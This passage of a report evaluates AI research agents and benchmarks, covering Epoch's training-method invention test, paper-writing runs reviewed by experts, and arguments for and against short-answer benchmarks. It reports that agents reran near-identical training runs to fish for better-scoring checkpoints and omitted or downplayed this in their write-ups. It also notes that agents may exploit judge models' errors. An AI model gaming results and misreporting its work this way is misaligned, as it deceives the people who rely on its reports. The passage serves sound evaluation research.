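The agents gave up on their best ideas too early. In the personas run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after about five. In the other run, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of that paper's original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The two agents used about 35% and 40% of their token budgets.

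A separate reviewing agent, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the experts' objections, but listed the most serious ones alongside minor complaints. The agents that wrote the paper responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than redesigning the study. A rubric for grading reports could easily miss this fault, because a heavily hedged report may contain few false statements.

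Two papers are too few to estimate how often such work would succeed. Before the runs, twelve colleagues gave a median 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. If that were the true rate for each paper, both would fail 49% of the time (0.7²). The reasons for the rejections are better evidence than the number of rejections, especially since GPT-5.6 Sol, in a different harness, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

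The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Conference reviews are noisy too. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. This noise matters most for borderline papers, and these were not borderline. A larger gap in the design is that no person attempted the same questions in six days, whereas the original authors had worked on them for months.

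Most web research doesn't involve running experiments, so an agent could fail this test and still write a good market analysis. But an agent doing web research can make a mistake much like the worst one in this test, such as reporting that no figures exist for Saudi robot sales after three searches find nothing.

### Inventing a training method

In October, Epoch ran a narrower test of originality, giving two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a technique for improving a language model after its main training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models had no internet access. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

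GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for the extra time its method took. Epoch judged that even this gain came from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method made almost no difference. Two newer models didn't match the SDPO paper's results, even though they had probably seen the paper during training.

Both original agents also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described some of its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned its repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention its own at all.

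This is a test of invention with one target method, so it doesn't show how well agents find and combine existing knowledge. But the misleading write-ups matter for any test that grades only the final text. Epoch's researchers discovered the agents' intentions by reading the transcripts, which a judge of reports normally doesn't see.

### The case for the benchmarks

The benchmarks measure the ability to find obscure facts, which research depends on. An agent can't weigh or build on a fact it can't find, and some systems still struggle to find facts. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes work by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, who tested six models with web search on questions about the news. The models were weakest at finding relevant reports.

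Better search also seems to help with professional tasks. Vals AI, which tests models, gave agents one search tool as their only access to the web while they worked on finance and legal tasks that experts had written:

| Model | With Exa's search | With the developer's own search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.4% | 37.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.8% | 35.5% |

Both models scored slightly higher with Exa, but neither reached 50% with either search service. Changing the service therefore solved only a small part of the problem.

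Scores have also risen alongside real improvements. The best BrowseComp scores rose from about 50% to more than 90% between early 2025 and mid-2026. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried giving AI tasks from his own job, and it failed all of them. By October, Epoch was using AI to partly automate its basic charts. Changes to the live web could also raise scores. Testing on a frozen set of pages, as Bosse and colleagues did, rules that out and lets testers compare models released at different times.

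Almost every measure of AI has risen since 2025, so rising scores on one benchmark are weak evidence that it measures research in particular. The rise shows that a new generation of agents is better than the last, but it is much less useful for choosing between two agents released in the same month.

The strongest practical argument for short-answer questions is that a model can check each answer in seconds, so a tester can use more than a thousand questions and measure an agent's accuracy to within about two percentage points. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each one took an expert days to review. A developer who wants to know whether a change to the search tool helped can't wait for that kind of review, and wouldn't learn much from two verdicts.

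### The case against them

An average score can look high even when none of the work is usable. Suppose a client will accept a report only if it meets all 20 of their requirements, and an agent meets each one 82% of the time. If the failures are independent, only 1.9% of the agent's reports will meet all 20. Real failures tend to cluster in certain reports, so the share of acceptable reports would be higher, but still far below 82%. Hong and colleagues note that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work in their October test, even those from the models that averaged 65%.

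Partial credit is still informative, because a report that meets most requirements may save its reader time. How much time depends on how quickly the reader can find the faults. A missing section on regulation is easy to spot, but only someone who understood token budgets would have noticed that the pilot experiment was faulty. Benchmark scores usually don't distinguish between these two kinds of fault.

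Benchmarks can also become less accurate when developers train agents to do well on them. Hong and colleagues compare some AI training to teaching a school student to pass the SAT, a US college admissions exam. If developers tune their agents to the format of BrowseComp, scores will rise faster than the agents' ability to find information. Every agent scored lower on *LiveBrowseComp*, and their ranking changed. Both results are consistent with this kind of tuning, though memory and the search service could also explain them. When a model judges reports, an agent may also learn to exploit the judge's errors. On BrowseComp, the leading agents now score too close to the ceiling for the differences between them to mean much.

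A study could settle part of this disagreement between supporters and critics. Testers could run the same agents on a short-answer benchmark, a report benchmark and a set of real requests, then ask the people who made the requests whether they would accept each report, without revealing which agent wrote it. The study would need many agents, because with 20 agents and an observed correlation of 0.7 between benchmark scores and acceptance rates, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.87.
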